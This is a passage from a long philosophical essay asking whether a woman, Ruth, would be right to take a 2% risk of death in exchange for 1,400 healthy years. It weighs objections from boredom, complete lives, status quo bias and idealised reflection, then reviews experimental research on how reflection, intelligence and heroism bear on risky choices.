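Part of what Riedener says about strangers may also apply to Ruth's own later centuries. If life changes a great deal in a thousand years, she can't now appreciate most of what would make her life good then. She could get used to the changes year by year, as she can't with strangers' lives, but Williams thought so long a life would go wrong anyway.

Williams took his example from Janáček's opera *The Makropulos Case*, in which a singer has lived for 300 years thanks to an elixir and is so bored that she refuses another dose. He thought an endless life would become intolerable for anyone. He also thought it would be worth wanting only if the person living it were really you and it offered something to the desires that now make you want to go on living.

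Gorman discusses two objections. Aaron Smuts points out that we acquire new desires as old ones fade, so an immortal's desires could change and overlap. John Martin Fischer asks why boredom should ruin an endless life when most of us put up with some boredom in an ordinary one. In reply, Gorman suggests that Williams meant a special kind of boredom, an emotional response to having no categorical desires left. If a person can pursue only a finite number of these desires, and each takes a finite time to exhaust, an immortal must eventually run out. Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

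Ruth's offer is much less daunting, because 1,400 years is finite and she could presumably stop earlier, as the singer does when she refuses the second dose. Suppose Ruth would live 40 more years if she refused, and would run out of desires after 300 if she accepted and survived. If she values all those years equally, her risk threshold is 1 − 40/300, or about 87%. Eventual boredom is therefore a poor reason to turn down the first few centuries, though it is a good reason not to want a life she couldn't leave.

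Another view is that a life can be complete. Ruth might want to raise her children, see them settled and grow old with her husband, and feel that such a life would lack nothing. This goes beyond the idea that added years have diminishing value, because she sees a good ending as part of her life's shape. She could decline more years without believing they would be dull.

Some evidence supports Bostrom's reply that people who say this are picturing the illness and loneliness of old age today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Patients still alive a year later would give up even less time.

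These patients were old and ill, and they still wanted more time. Their wish looks categorical by Williams's test, since it concerns whether they will be alive at all. But they were asked about one year, and someone can want another year every time she is asked without regretting that she won't have a thousand. The study is good evidence against the idea that people stop wanting to live at about 80. It is weaker evidence about Ruth, who may badly want to stay alive at 85 and still think now that she will have had enough by then.

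Even a firm belief in complete lives wouldn't by itself justify refusing a 2% risk of death. Suppose Ruth gives no value to any years after the next 40. She would lose those 40 years if she died now, but the better future might also improve them. If it made them just over 2% better, the risk would be worth taking. To refuse, she would have to believe that good health and the future's other benefits would barely improve her life, or give extra weight to the worst outcome.

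The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between avoiding death out of fear and avoiding it out of love of life. He finds it hard to extend the second kind of reason very far into the future, because he can't easily imagine what career success would be like over thousands of years. Although he is excited about living for a very long time, in practice most of his long-term motivation for avoiding death comes from fear. This should worry people who accept the gamble as much as people who refuse it. Someone who would risk her life to gain 1,400 years might want those years mainly because she fears death.

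Ngo notes that some people have lost their fear of death by changing how they think about personal identity, whether through meditation, drugs or philosophical argument. He asks whether they have learned something or come to value different things. If they have learned something, fearing death may just be a common mistake. If their values have changed, death may be terrible by some people's values and mostly fine by others', even when the people are otherwise alike. Ngo finds both conclusions a bit weird and sees no sharp line between them. On either reading, a fully informed person could calmly refuse, but only on the second could an equally well-informed person still dread death without being confused. Ngo also suspects that many people have merely suppressed their fear, and that their hostility to life extension protects them from it. He warns against assuming that others are like him,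 and the warning is wise because a critic could dismiss almost any contented refusal as suppression.

### Status quo bias

Ruth may also be attached to her present lifespan only because it is the one she has. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we should ask whether they think it would also be bad to decrease it. If so, they have to explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect they prefer it only because it is the present amount.

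Ruth wouldn't want to live only 30 more years instead of 40. If she also says that she wouldn't want 1,400, she has to explain what is so good about 40, a number that results from evolution and modern medicine, not from any choice of hers. She might say that 40 years would make her life complete because she could finish what she has begun. But someone with a much shorter life expectancy would probably have found the same reasoning just as convincing, and would have considered a shorter life complete.

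Ruth can reply that she has nothing against 1,400 years and only objects to a 2% risk of dying now. So the test needs to include the risk. Imagine that she already lives in the better future. She has a 2% chance of dying today, and if she survives she can expect 1,400 years. A doctor offers a treatment that removes today's risk but leaves her with 40 years to live. The odds and lifespans are the same as in the original gamble, and only the default has changed. If she would turn the treatment down, as many people surely would, her original refusal seems to have depended on which option she started with.

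The philosopher G. A. Cohen provides the best reply. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, he defended a preference for keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. For example, he would have hated to lose an old eraser he had used since he became a lecturer, even if he could have had a perfect copy, because he valued that particular eraser. This applies far more strongly to people. A mother who wouldn't exchange her son for a slightly kinder and cleverer boy has no bias that better reasoning would correct.

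If Cohen is right, Ruth can give different answers in the two cases without contradicting herself, because in both she is protecting the life and the people she already has. In the original case, these are her present home and family. In the reversed case, she has already built a life among people who expect to live for centuries, and the treatment would take her away from them. Cohen didn't claim that such attachments always take priority, so a large enough gain could still outweigh them.

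His reply defends Ruth's attachment to particular people and to a way of life, but not an attachment to the number 40. We can find out which she has by asking whether she would take the longer life if it carried no risk and she could keep everything she loves. If she would still refuse, she objects to the length itself, and Cohen's argument doesn't support her. If she would accept, her case depends on what the better future would do to her family. She has something to conserve by refusing if that future would end their life together. But her husband and children will also die if nothing changes, and if the same medicine would save them too, her wish to keep them becomes a reason to want that future.

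## The view that idealisation gives no single or binding answer

Arguing about what Ruth would want on reflection is worthwhile only if she would reach a single answer and that answer has some claim on her now. Critics of idealisation suspect that she could reflect well and reach different answers. Even if she always reached the same one, they think she could reasonably ask why it should bind her.

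### The same facts in a different order

Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot programmed with a single goal, making paperclips. We could make the robot as knowledgeable and intelligent as we liked without changing its goal, and see what it did. People have no such line of code to hold fixed. Their desires, beliefs and habits are tangled together, and how we turn them into a clear set of values may affect what those values are.

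Suppose that, in invented units, Ruth's attraction to the long life has a strength of 10 and her dread of a 2% risk of leaving her children has a strength of 12, so she currently refuses. She then spends a year informing herself: six months learning what centuries of healthy life would be like, and six months with families in which a mother of small children has died. Whichever she does first strengthens the related consideration by 10. The second strengthens the other consideration by only 5, because she sees it in the light of what she has already learned.

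| | Attraction of the long life | Dread of leaving the children | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | 10 | 12 | Refuse |
| After a year that starts with the long life | 20 | 17 | Accept |
| After a year that starts with the families | 15 | 22 | Refuse |

If she starts with the long life, she gets used to thinking in centuries, and when she meets the families she notices how many of the children grew up happy. If she starts with the families, she hears about the long life after watching a four-year-old ask when his mother is coming back. Either way, by the end of the year she knows the same facts, believes nothing false and has made no error of logic.

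One could object that the weaker effect of the second six months is an ordinary bias, which an idealised Ruth would overcome. If her two answers converged as she reviewed the facts, the objection would be right and a year would have been too short. But the order in which she learned the facts might have some lasting effects. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. You may eventually read everything you would have read without her, but you will read it as a different person. Nobody knows how much of that difference would persist in someone with unlimited time to think.

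If we instead gave each consideration its full effect, the strengths would be 20 and 22, and Ruth would refuse. But she can't do both things first. Two copies of her could each do one, but then somebody would have to decide how to combine their reports.

It is also hard to say which influences count as learning. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who finds out that it would do the same to him. If the altruist's idealised self has read everything, it has read this novel and believes the novel taught it something true. The altruist might call that brainwashing. One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever the message, as a hypnotist's might. But Ruth's love for her children came about in much the same way, since she would have loved whichever two children she had. Discounting every influence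 of this kind would mean discounting her reason for refusing, along with most of what people live for.

### Choosing how to reflect

Perhaps Ruth should choose the method of reflection herself. She might decide to trust whatever she concludes on calm mornings after talking to her husband. But she can be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the gamble. And if her chosen method led her to stop loving her husband, she would probably give it up. A rule that made her method binding would forbid this, although it isn't obvious why her opinions about reflection should outrank her love for him.

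Some people would also choose a bad method. A man might decide to consult one preacher and read nothing else. We want to say that he wouldn't choose this if he were better informed, but then someone has to choose how to inform him. Carlsmith compares this to picking the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. We could require that people who have been through a method endorse it afterwards, but people can also endorse having been brainwashed. Ruth would be glad she had reflected whether it made her more willing to take risks or more cautious.

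Adding checks leads to a regress. Suppose Ruth's considered answer is whatever ten copies of her would say after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more copies to check the checkers. This is a problem for the claim that one particular procedure determines what is right for Ruth, because wherever we stop, a longer process might have found a mistake. It is no objection to any real decision, since in practice everyone has to stop somewhere.

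The longer process could also produce somebody Ruth wouldn't recognise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. It tells him that the light is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong. Ruth could at least follow the reasons of a version of herself who had slept well and read the medical evidence, though that version would know far less than Carlsmith's.

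### Comparing lives from the inside

Even a procedure that everyone agreed on might be impossible to carry out. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls that he, Connie Rosati, Velleman and Loeb had all objected to full-information theories because they did not see how anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life open to her. Sobel's example was a person's possible first kisses. To compare them, the idealised self would have to know what each is like as a first kiss, but after one she can't have another first kiss. We could imagine wiping her memory each time, but she would need the memories back to compare the kisses, and she would then remember each one as someone who has had a hundred.

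Ruth's choice has the same difficulty. Part of the experience of having 40 years left is knowing that there will be no more. A woman who had lived for 1,400 years could hardly feel that urgency, and one who had lived only the 40 wouldn't know what the centuries were like. Rosati added that what someone can appreciate about a life depends on her character and outlook. A being who could appreciate every possible life from the inside might have too little of Ruth's character left for us to learn much about Ruth from its preferences.

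The objection is strongest against the idea of a complete and exact ranking. Ruth has only two options to compare, and a rough understanding of them is often enough. She doesn't need to experience 1,400 years of torture to know that she would rather have 40 ordinary years. The comparison is harder when the options are close, or when living through one of them would change what she wants.

In "Becoming a Vampire", the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say a human can't understand what it is like. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and your friends' enthusiasm is doubtful evidence because they now have the preferences of vampires.

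In a talk on the same subject, Paul compares this with choosing between durian and pineapple for breakfast in Thailand when you have never tasted durian, which some people love and others find repulsive. You can't prefer one taste to the other because you don't know what durian tastes like. You can toss a coin over breakfast, but the choice is much harder when the new experience will also change who you are, as it might for a deaf person considering a cochlear implant or a couple considering their first child.

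Ruth has already been through one such change. Suppose that at 25 she would have taken the gamble with little hesitation, but now that she has two children, she refuses. By becoming a mother, she learned what it is like to love a child and also gained something new to care about. She doesn't think she should defer to her childless self, even though her younger self may have reasoned perfectly well. But if she took the gamble and survived, then after 200 years in the better future she might not think she should defer to her present self either. What she would want after living both lives may therefore depend on which one she lived last.

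Paul concludes that we should choose based on whether we want to discover who we will become. That is sensible advice about parenthood, but it is incomplete for the gamble, because Ruth would also have to decide whether the discovery was worth a 2% risk of dying. Paul finds it unsatisfying to make such a personal choice using statistics about how other people have fared, and Ruth would have no statistics on 1,400-year lives because nobody has yet lived that long. Her ignorance doesn't favour refusing either, since the unfamiliar life could as easily be better than she imagines as worse.

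### People who are coherent and strange

Even if Ruth always reached the same answer, different people might reach very different ones. Smith expected fully rational people to converge. The philosopher Sharon Street argued against this kind of expectation in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to a character of Parfit's who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will be just as bad when it comes. Another character is a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. They have all the facts, and their values fit together, so on her view they are not mistaken about what they have reason to do.

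If a considered value only has to survive reflection, even eccentric attitudes to the gamble can count as considered values. One man might accept a 60% risk of death to see the year 3000 because he likes round numbers. Another might refuse any medical risk, however small, in a month with an R in its name, and arrange his life so that this never conflicts with anything else he wants.

Many philosophers think that any theory with this consequence must be wrong. Street answers that the characters look confused mainly because we learn so little about them from the stories. A fully described character would be alien and perhaps dangerous, but would not have reasoned badly. Her answer is plausible for the man who avoids months with an R, provided that he has thought it through. Hardly anyone would still have such values after thinking them through, so in practice we would be right to suspect an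 error or a compulsion. On Street's view, though, Ruth's refusal gets no extra authority from being easier to sympathise with, because passing the test shows only that the value is really hers.

### Small steps, ranges and the hope of agreement

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Carlsmith that idealisation doesn't really work as a definition of what is good, but he defended it as a rule of thumb. In his view, we can take small steps, trusting the person we become at each one to choose the next, rather than leap to a being the size of a galaxy. Ruth, exhausted by a week with a sick toddler, would gladly let a rested Ruth decide how to continue. The rested Ruth might spend a month talking to doctors and old friends, and after that month she could choose the next step.

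This avoids handing the decision to a stranger, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. If each step made the long life 1% more attractive, Ruth might not notice any of them, yet after 70 steps it would be twice as attractive. A different series of steps, just as small and as welcome at the time, could double her dread of leaving the children. Christiano himself said that the rule loses its value once we have dealt with the most obvious problems. He also thought that even simple improvements can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

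A different reply accepts that idealisation gives more than one answer. Carlsmith points out that some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Similarly, his possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but none of the plausible ones wants to spend its life eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he spent his life that way.

We can apply this to Ruth's year of reflection by supposing that her dread is proportional to the risk. If she studies the long life first, she ends up accepting any risk up to about 2.4%. If she meets the families first, her limit is about 1.4%. In either order, she accepts a 1% risk and refuses a 3% one. The order makes a difference only between the two limits, where we can say that both answers are permissible.

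How useful idealisation is depends on how wide its range of answers is. The thresholds for 1,400 years in the enjoyed outcome ran from 37% to 97%, depending on how a woman values her later years. If reflection could lead the same woman to any of those valuations, and she cared only about self-interest, she would accept a 2% risk on all of them. She would accept a 60% risk on three and refuse it on two, so idealisation would leave that choice to her. A range this wide still rules out some mistakes, but it can't settle most of the hard cases.

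The most optimistic reply is that the differences would disappear with enough reflection. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a related hope for a whole society in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think it unlikely that, in reasonably good conditions after the arrival of AGI, most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

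Proponents of this view don't think today's agreement about values is good evidence of future agreement. People who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People now agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy next year, for example, but two people might want completely different things from their thousandth year, and one of them might not want to live that long.

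The main argument for this view considers whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, Forethought's essay suggests that many people would find them strange and be unwilling to act on them. Someone might accept that she ought to risk her life for strangers in the future and do nothing about it, or she might avoid finding out whether she ought to. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even with their facts and logic corrected, they would still have to decide how much weight to give their intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, how far to let reflection change their present views, and whether they care about being consistent.

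MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind a far more demanding kind of agreement than Ruth's case requires. On their view, two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what an almost ideal future would contain. Whether to take a 2% risk has only two answers, and people can agree on one while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The different Ruths also begin with the same values, which makes agreement among them more likely. But each still has to decide how far to trust an intuition or how far to depart from her original values, and they could decide differently.

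People might also ignore their reflective selves. In Forethought's example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, you would no longer think their interests deserved special weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would dismiss this kind of reflection as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their reflective self as undesirably alien. They have no survey to support this, though it is easy to imagine Ruth seeing her reflective self as alien. It would not be enough for the reflective self to explain her reasons, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought might mean as little to her today as a lecture on online privacy would have meant to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

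Ruth already has firm convictions, so she has something to lose by deferring to reflection. If good reflection can lead to different answers, she could give up what she cares about most for the more or less arbitrary result of one procedure. The argument that she has nothing to lose is that if all good reflection leads to the same answer, she will benefit from reaching it, and if it doesn't, one answer is as good as another. One of Carlsmith's readers replied that this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled.

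### Why an informed self should have a say

Even if every good procedure would lead Ruth to the same answer, she could still ask what that answer has to do with her. The philosopher David Enoch raised a version of this problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005), using the example of a watch. You replace the battery so that the watch shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason to replace the battery, because the watch would always be correct.

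Many of the theories behind idealisation hold that things are good for Ruth because she wants them. But if her wants make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. Correcting her wants would make sense if they detected an independent fact about what is good for her, but these theories deny that there is such a fact. As Sobel recounts the argument, Enoch grants that informed wants may give more believable results than actual ones, but objects that choosing them for that reason is ad hoc. Enoch also accepts that people trust their wants more when they are well informed, but he thinks this is because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are discovering something independent of those wants. He allows that someone who aims to revise our ordinary idea of value might escape the problem.

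Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what each option would really be like. A careful tester who wants to find out which ice cream you like best will clean your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time and vary the order. She can do this without any idea of which one you ought to prefer. If you want something only because you have a false picture of it, in a sense you don't want the thing itself. This also explains why an informed preference needn't seem foreign to us. Nobody feels alienated when a parent says "try it, you might like it". Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* answers Sobel directly and maintains the objection.

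The ice cream test gives a good reason to correct Joan's mistake about the odds, but much less reason to make Ruth braver, more impartial or more consistent. Sobel's argument supports only giving a person an accurate picture of the options. Any further change needs some other justification, such as Ruth's own wish to be braver.

The comparison also depends on the taster staying the same. Tasting vanilla doesn't change what you want from ice cream, so a glass of water and a different tasting order are enough to make the test fair. But six months with bereaved families might change Ruth permanently. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't give an accurate forecast. So an informed self deserves more trust about the odds, which it can forecast well, than about what the centuries would be like.

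The philosopher Donald Hubin proposed a simpler alternative: rely on what a person already wants for its own sake, and use information only to work out how to get it. If she gets something and is disappointed, that suggests she never wanted it for its own sake. This proposal also corrects Joan, but it excludes any new desire that Ruth might acquire by learning more.

Carlsmith goes further and says that nobody has to obey their idealised self. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self. What we would want under certain conditions is one more fact about the world, and we still have to decide how to respond to it.

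This doesn't excuse Joan's refusal, which defeats her own purpose. Carlsmith agrees that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already want. But Ruth can reject a wiser self's advice without defeating her own purpose, as long as that purpose is to stay with her family and the gamble really does put that at risk.

### An informed yes and an actual no

Imagine Ruth's surgeon has a perfect record of predicting what people would want on reflection. He tells her that she would accept the operation if she thought about it long enough. She listens, understands the risk, and says no. It would clearly be wrong for him to sedate her and operate.

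In 1993 the High Court in London heard the case of C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had developed gangrene in his foot. His surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at no more than 15%. C refused the amputation and recovered after less drastic treatment, though his recovery doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. He then asked the court to prevent any later amputation without his consent. The judge ruled in his favour because C had understood and believed what the doctors told him and had made a clear choice. The judge had to decide only whether the actual C was able to make the decision, not what a healthier or wiser C would have wanted.

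A refusal can stand even when it is a mistake. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody in England and Wales may treat an adult as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. If Joan is so ill that she can't understand any figure other than 50%, she may be unable to make this decision, and someone else may have to make it in her interests. If she understands the figures but distrusts surgeons, the choice is still hers. The surgeon can show her his results and suggest she ask another hospital.

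One reason for this restraint is that doctors are often wrong about what a patient would want. That reason doesn't apply to the surgeon with the perfect record, but he still shouldn't operate. He can predict what Ruth would permit in other circumstances, but it is her body and she hasn't given him permission now. Doctors do act on their best estimate of what an unconscious patient would want, because they can't ask her, but they don't need that estimate once a patient has given an answer.

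John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible rather than certain, Mill thought that only the man himself could judge whether crossing was worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. The gamble also involves a danger rather than a certainty, so Mill's reasoning protects both the person who accepts it and the person who refuses.

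A person's actual consent carries less weight than an actual refusal if the consent rests on an error. Suppose a volunteer agrees to the operation because she thinks the risk is 2%, but her surgeon knows that it is 50% and that she would refuse if he told her. He shouldn't operate until he has told her, because until then he doesn't have her informed consent. He can also decline to operate if he thinks the operation is reckless, even if she still wants it once she knows the risk.

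The surgeon's prediction can still be useful to Ruth. If she trusts his record, she has good evidence that she is overlooking something, and she might ask him what it is, take another month or talk to her husband again. She might also ask how he thinks her mind would change. She should probably listen if he says she would come to see the odds differently, but if he says she would come to care less about her children, she has good reason not to pursue it further.

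## Evidence on how reflection, information and intelligence change such choices

No real surgeon can predict what Ruth would want on reflection, and researchers have never observed anyone's idealised self. They can only approximate parts of the process by asking people to reconsider their choices, comparing people with high and low scores on intelligence tests, or questioning patients who have lived through things that most of us can only imagine. Most of this research concerns money, medical care or emergencies, so its relevance to Ruth depends on how closely her choice resembles those.

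### Second thoughts about risky choices

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports an experiment that approximates two parts of idealisation, careful reasoning and coherence, without giving people new facts about their options. It cites Railton and Smith in support of the experiment. The researchers gave 596 Cornell University students imaginary choices about retirement. In one version, a student could have $150,000 to spend every year from the age of 65, or a gamble with equal chances of $225,000 and $108,000. The students saw the same gambles in several forms, for instance as two successive coin flips and as a single draw with the same overall odds. Many chose differently when only the form had changed. The researchers then showed them their conflicting choices side by side, asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ, and let them revise their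 answers.

Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and did it all again. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their rate of inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Cycles, in which a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer. At first they appeared in 38.1% of the sets of choices that could have formed one, and by the end in 5.3%.

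The students might have changed their answers just because they were asked about them. To check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked about choices that were already consistent, and the students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones. This is reassuring, but a student who sees that two of her answers conflict may still guess that the experimenter wants them to match.

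Reflection made the students' choices more consistent, but not clearly bolder or more cautious. Benjamin and colleagues used a statistical model to separate each student's attitude to risk from random error in her choices. The random error fell by about 70%, while average risk aversion showed no systematic change. If the same held for a risk of death, reflection would make Nora's answers more consistent but leave her as cautious as before.

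The students did shift slightly towards the riskier options as they revised. According to the model, this was because they had never been very cautious. Their γ for retirement spending was only about 0.67, which made the gambles worth taking for most of them, so many of their cautious choices were mistakes. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a γ of 0.7 made any risk short of certain extinction acceptable, but this doesn't show that the Cornell students would accept such a risk. They were about 21 and imagining incomes more than 40 years away, and the worst they faced was a poorer retirement.

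The students' own explanations are harder to interpret. When they revised an inconsistent choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers in favour of consistency, since deliberation may have helped students who gave the second answer to understand their preferences better. But we would also expect the second answer if the procedure had given them new preferences, as a year of reflection might do to Ruth.

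The return visit partly tests whether reflection uncovers preferences that were there all along. If it does, a student's final choices in the two sessions should agree more than her initial choices did. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of initial choices agreed, compared with 77.7% of final choices. So they seem to have been moving towards stable preferences, but more than a fifth of their final choices still differed between sessions only a few weeks apart.

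Some students chose differently between the same two options depending on whether they had given up a safe income to get there. This inconsistency was about as common after reflection (14.2%) as before it (13.9%). Ruth does something similar if she refuses the gamble but would also refuse a treatment that reversed it, because her answers depend on where she started as well as on the odds. The students' persistence doesn't prove that this is rational, but it is some evidence that people can see the inconsistency and still stand by it.

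### Do people want to be consistent?

An idealisation that makes people more coherent is easier to defend if they want to be coherent. As a rough measure of this, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Participants then chose between gambles and were shown any conflicts between their choices and their rules. Benjamin and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the work, report that people selected the standard rules of rational choice about 85% of the time. When a choice broke a rule they had selected, they changed the choice in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many people regard such violations as mistakes.

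Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found that this conclusion held for only two of the six. One is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other is that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on which other options are available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second rule, though the effects were smaller.

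Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for a rule called independence. Under this rule, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must still prefer it after the same chance of the same third outcome is added to both. Independence is the rule that matters most in Nora's case, because Harsanyi's inference that she must place little value on the better future depends on it. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often fail to notice when they break the more complicated rules. If so, we can't tell from this result whether people like Nora reject independence or haven't understood it.

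Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give more direct support to people like Nora. They suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules look attractive by listing them alongside rules that required the opposite. In their experiment in Bonn, they offered only standard rules and showed people all their relevant choices again, including those that broke no rule. Their main analysis covers 237 people and four rules. In about a quarter of cases, someone broke a rule and then gave a response the researchers could clearly classify. About 30% of these violations were mistakes, which people corrected while endorsing the rule. In the other 70%, people declined to endorse the rule and kept breaking it.

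One pair of gambles shows why somebody might do this. Both pay €30 with a probability of 20%. The first also pays €9 with a probability of 42%, and the second pays €9 with a probability of 38%. Otherwise they pay nothing. The first is better on any ordinary calculation. But both gambles depend on the same draw, and one time in five the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might choose the second and not consider it an error.

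Regret of this kind is unlikely to explain a refusal to risk one's life, because a woman can't regret the operation if it kills her. She is more likely to regret refusing it, perhaps at 75 when her health fails. The Bonn experiment shows that people can knowingly keep unusual attitudes to risk, but their reasons may not apply to the gamble.

The 70% may also be too high. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as intentional if someone turns down a rule, breaks it and then changes nothing. This would include participants who did so because they were bored after an hour and a half in the laboratory. For the rule that forbids choosing a plainly worse gamble, mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

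The Bonn experiment and the Nielsen and Rehbeck experiment began with similar rules but reached nearly opposite conclusions. Herweg and colleagues think the earlier experiment presented the rules and conflicts in a way that favoured the rules. If they are right, the difference in results is a small, practical example of Carlsmith's worry that how we help people reflect can affect what they conclude.

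### More intelligence or fewer slips

Researchers can't make someone far more intelligent and see how her choices change, so they compare people whose intelligence already differs. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues gave a representative sample of roughly 1,000 German adults choices with real money at stake, along with two parts of a widely used IQ test. They and other researchers have argued that more intelligent people tend to be less averse to risk. Benjamin and colleagues found the same tendency at Cornell.

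Andersson and colleagues argued in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* that errors in choosing can look like risk aversion, which makes it harder to conclude that a more intelligent Ruth would take the gamble. Imagine 100 people who would all accept a particular bet if they thought clearly. Eighty of them accept it, while the other 20 are confused by the question and answer at random. About ten of those 20 will refuse, so the confused group looks much more cautious than the rest, although nobody in it has any special fear of risk. If we offer all 100 people a terrible bet instead, about ten of the confused group will accept it, and the same group will look reckless.

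This would explain a pattern found across many studies by Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2018) in *On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference*. People with higher ability tend to be more willing to take advantageous risks and better at avoiding harmful ones. This fits better with ability helping people tell good risks from bad ones than with a loss of fear, which would lead them to take more of both. The link may be modest, however. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that it varies with the kind of risk and is weaker than some earlier studies suggested.

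For a self-interested person, a 2% risk of death in exchange for 1,400 years is a good bet on almost any valuation of those years, so mistaken answers will nearly always be refusals, which look like caution. If a survey found that 30% of people refused, some would be people like Ruth and Nora, but others would have misread the question or muddled the odds. Greater intelligence should reduce the number who make such mistakes, but there is no sign here that it would change the number of people like Ruth and Nora.

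Comparing different people is also a poor way to learn how one person's choices would change if they became more intelligent. Adults who do well on IQ tests may differ from others in education, income and health, any of which could affect how much risk they can bear. And the gap between a high score and an average one is tiny compared with the gap between any of us and Carlsmith's being with a brain the size of a galaxy.

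### People who have risked their lives

*Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) examined whether people who risked their lives for others thought about it first. The study collected press interviews in which 51 Carnegie Hero Medal recipients explained their decisions. The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission awards this medal to civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone else. Then 312 people recruited online rated accounts of decisions from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned).

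The rescuers' explanations averaged 2.61, close to the 2.84 average for ordinary people's accounts of following their intuition and far below the 6.23 average for accounts of careful reasoning. One rescuer, Christine Marty, a 21-year-old student who saved a 69-year-old from a car during a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

Lack of time to think might explain the result, so Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to estimate how long each rescuer had to act. The typical estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases, and rescuers with more time did not describe their decisions as more deliberate. But even two minutes would be too short for what Brandt or Smith would call reflection.

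The interviews have other weaknesses, several of which Rand and Epstein acknowledge. Rescuers may misremember what they were thinking, and journalists choose whom to quote. Rescuers who died couldn't be interviewed, and *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died in the attempt. Most importantly, the study includes no bystanders who had the same opportunity and held back. If many of them held back after stopping to think, that might suggest deliberation discourages rescue, but they might equally have frozen.

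Rand and Epstein suggest that people learn to help others because it usually benefits them among friends, family and colleagues, and that the habit then carries over to emergencies in which helping is extremely dangerous. Even if they are right, the habit's origin doesn't settle whether a person would keep it on reflection. A critic could call heroism an overextended habit that careful thought would correct, but Marty was thankful afterwards, when she had plenty of time to think, which is at least a sign that she endorsed what she did.

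Some people reflect long before the emergency. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* examines testimonies from the 2019 London Bridge attack, including that of a man named Frost. He grew up in South Africa, where he saw violence under apartheid and bullying at school, and he said he had taught himself to "override" his fear when someone else was in need. His response to the attack could therefore have been both quick and considered.

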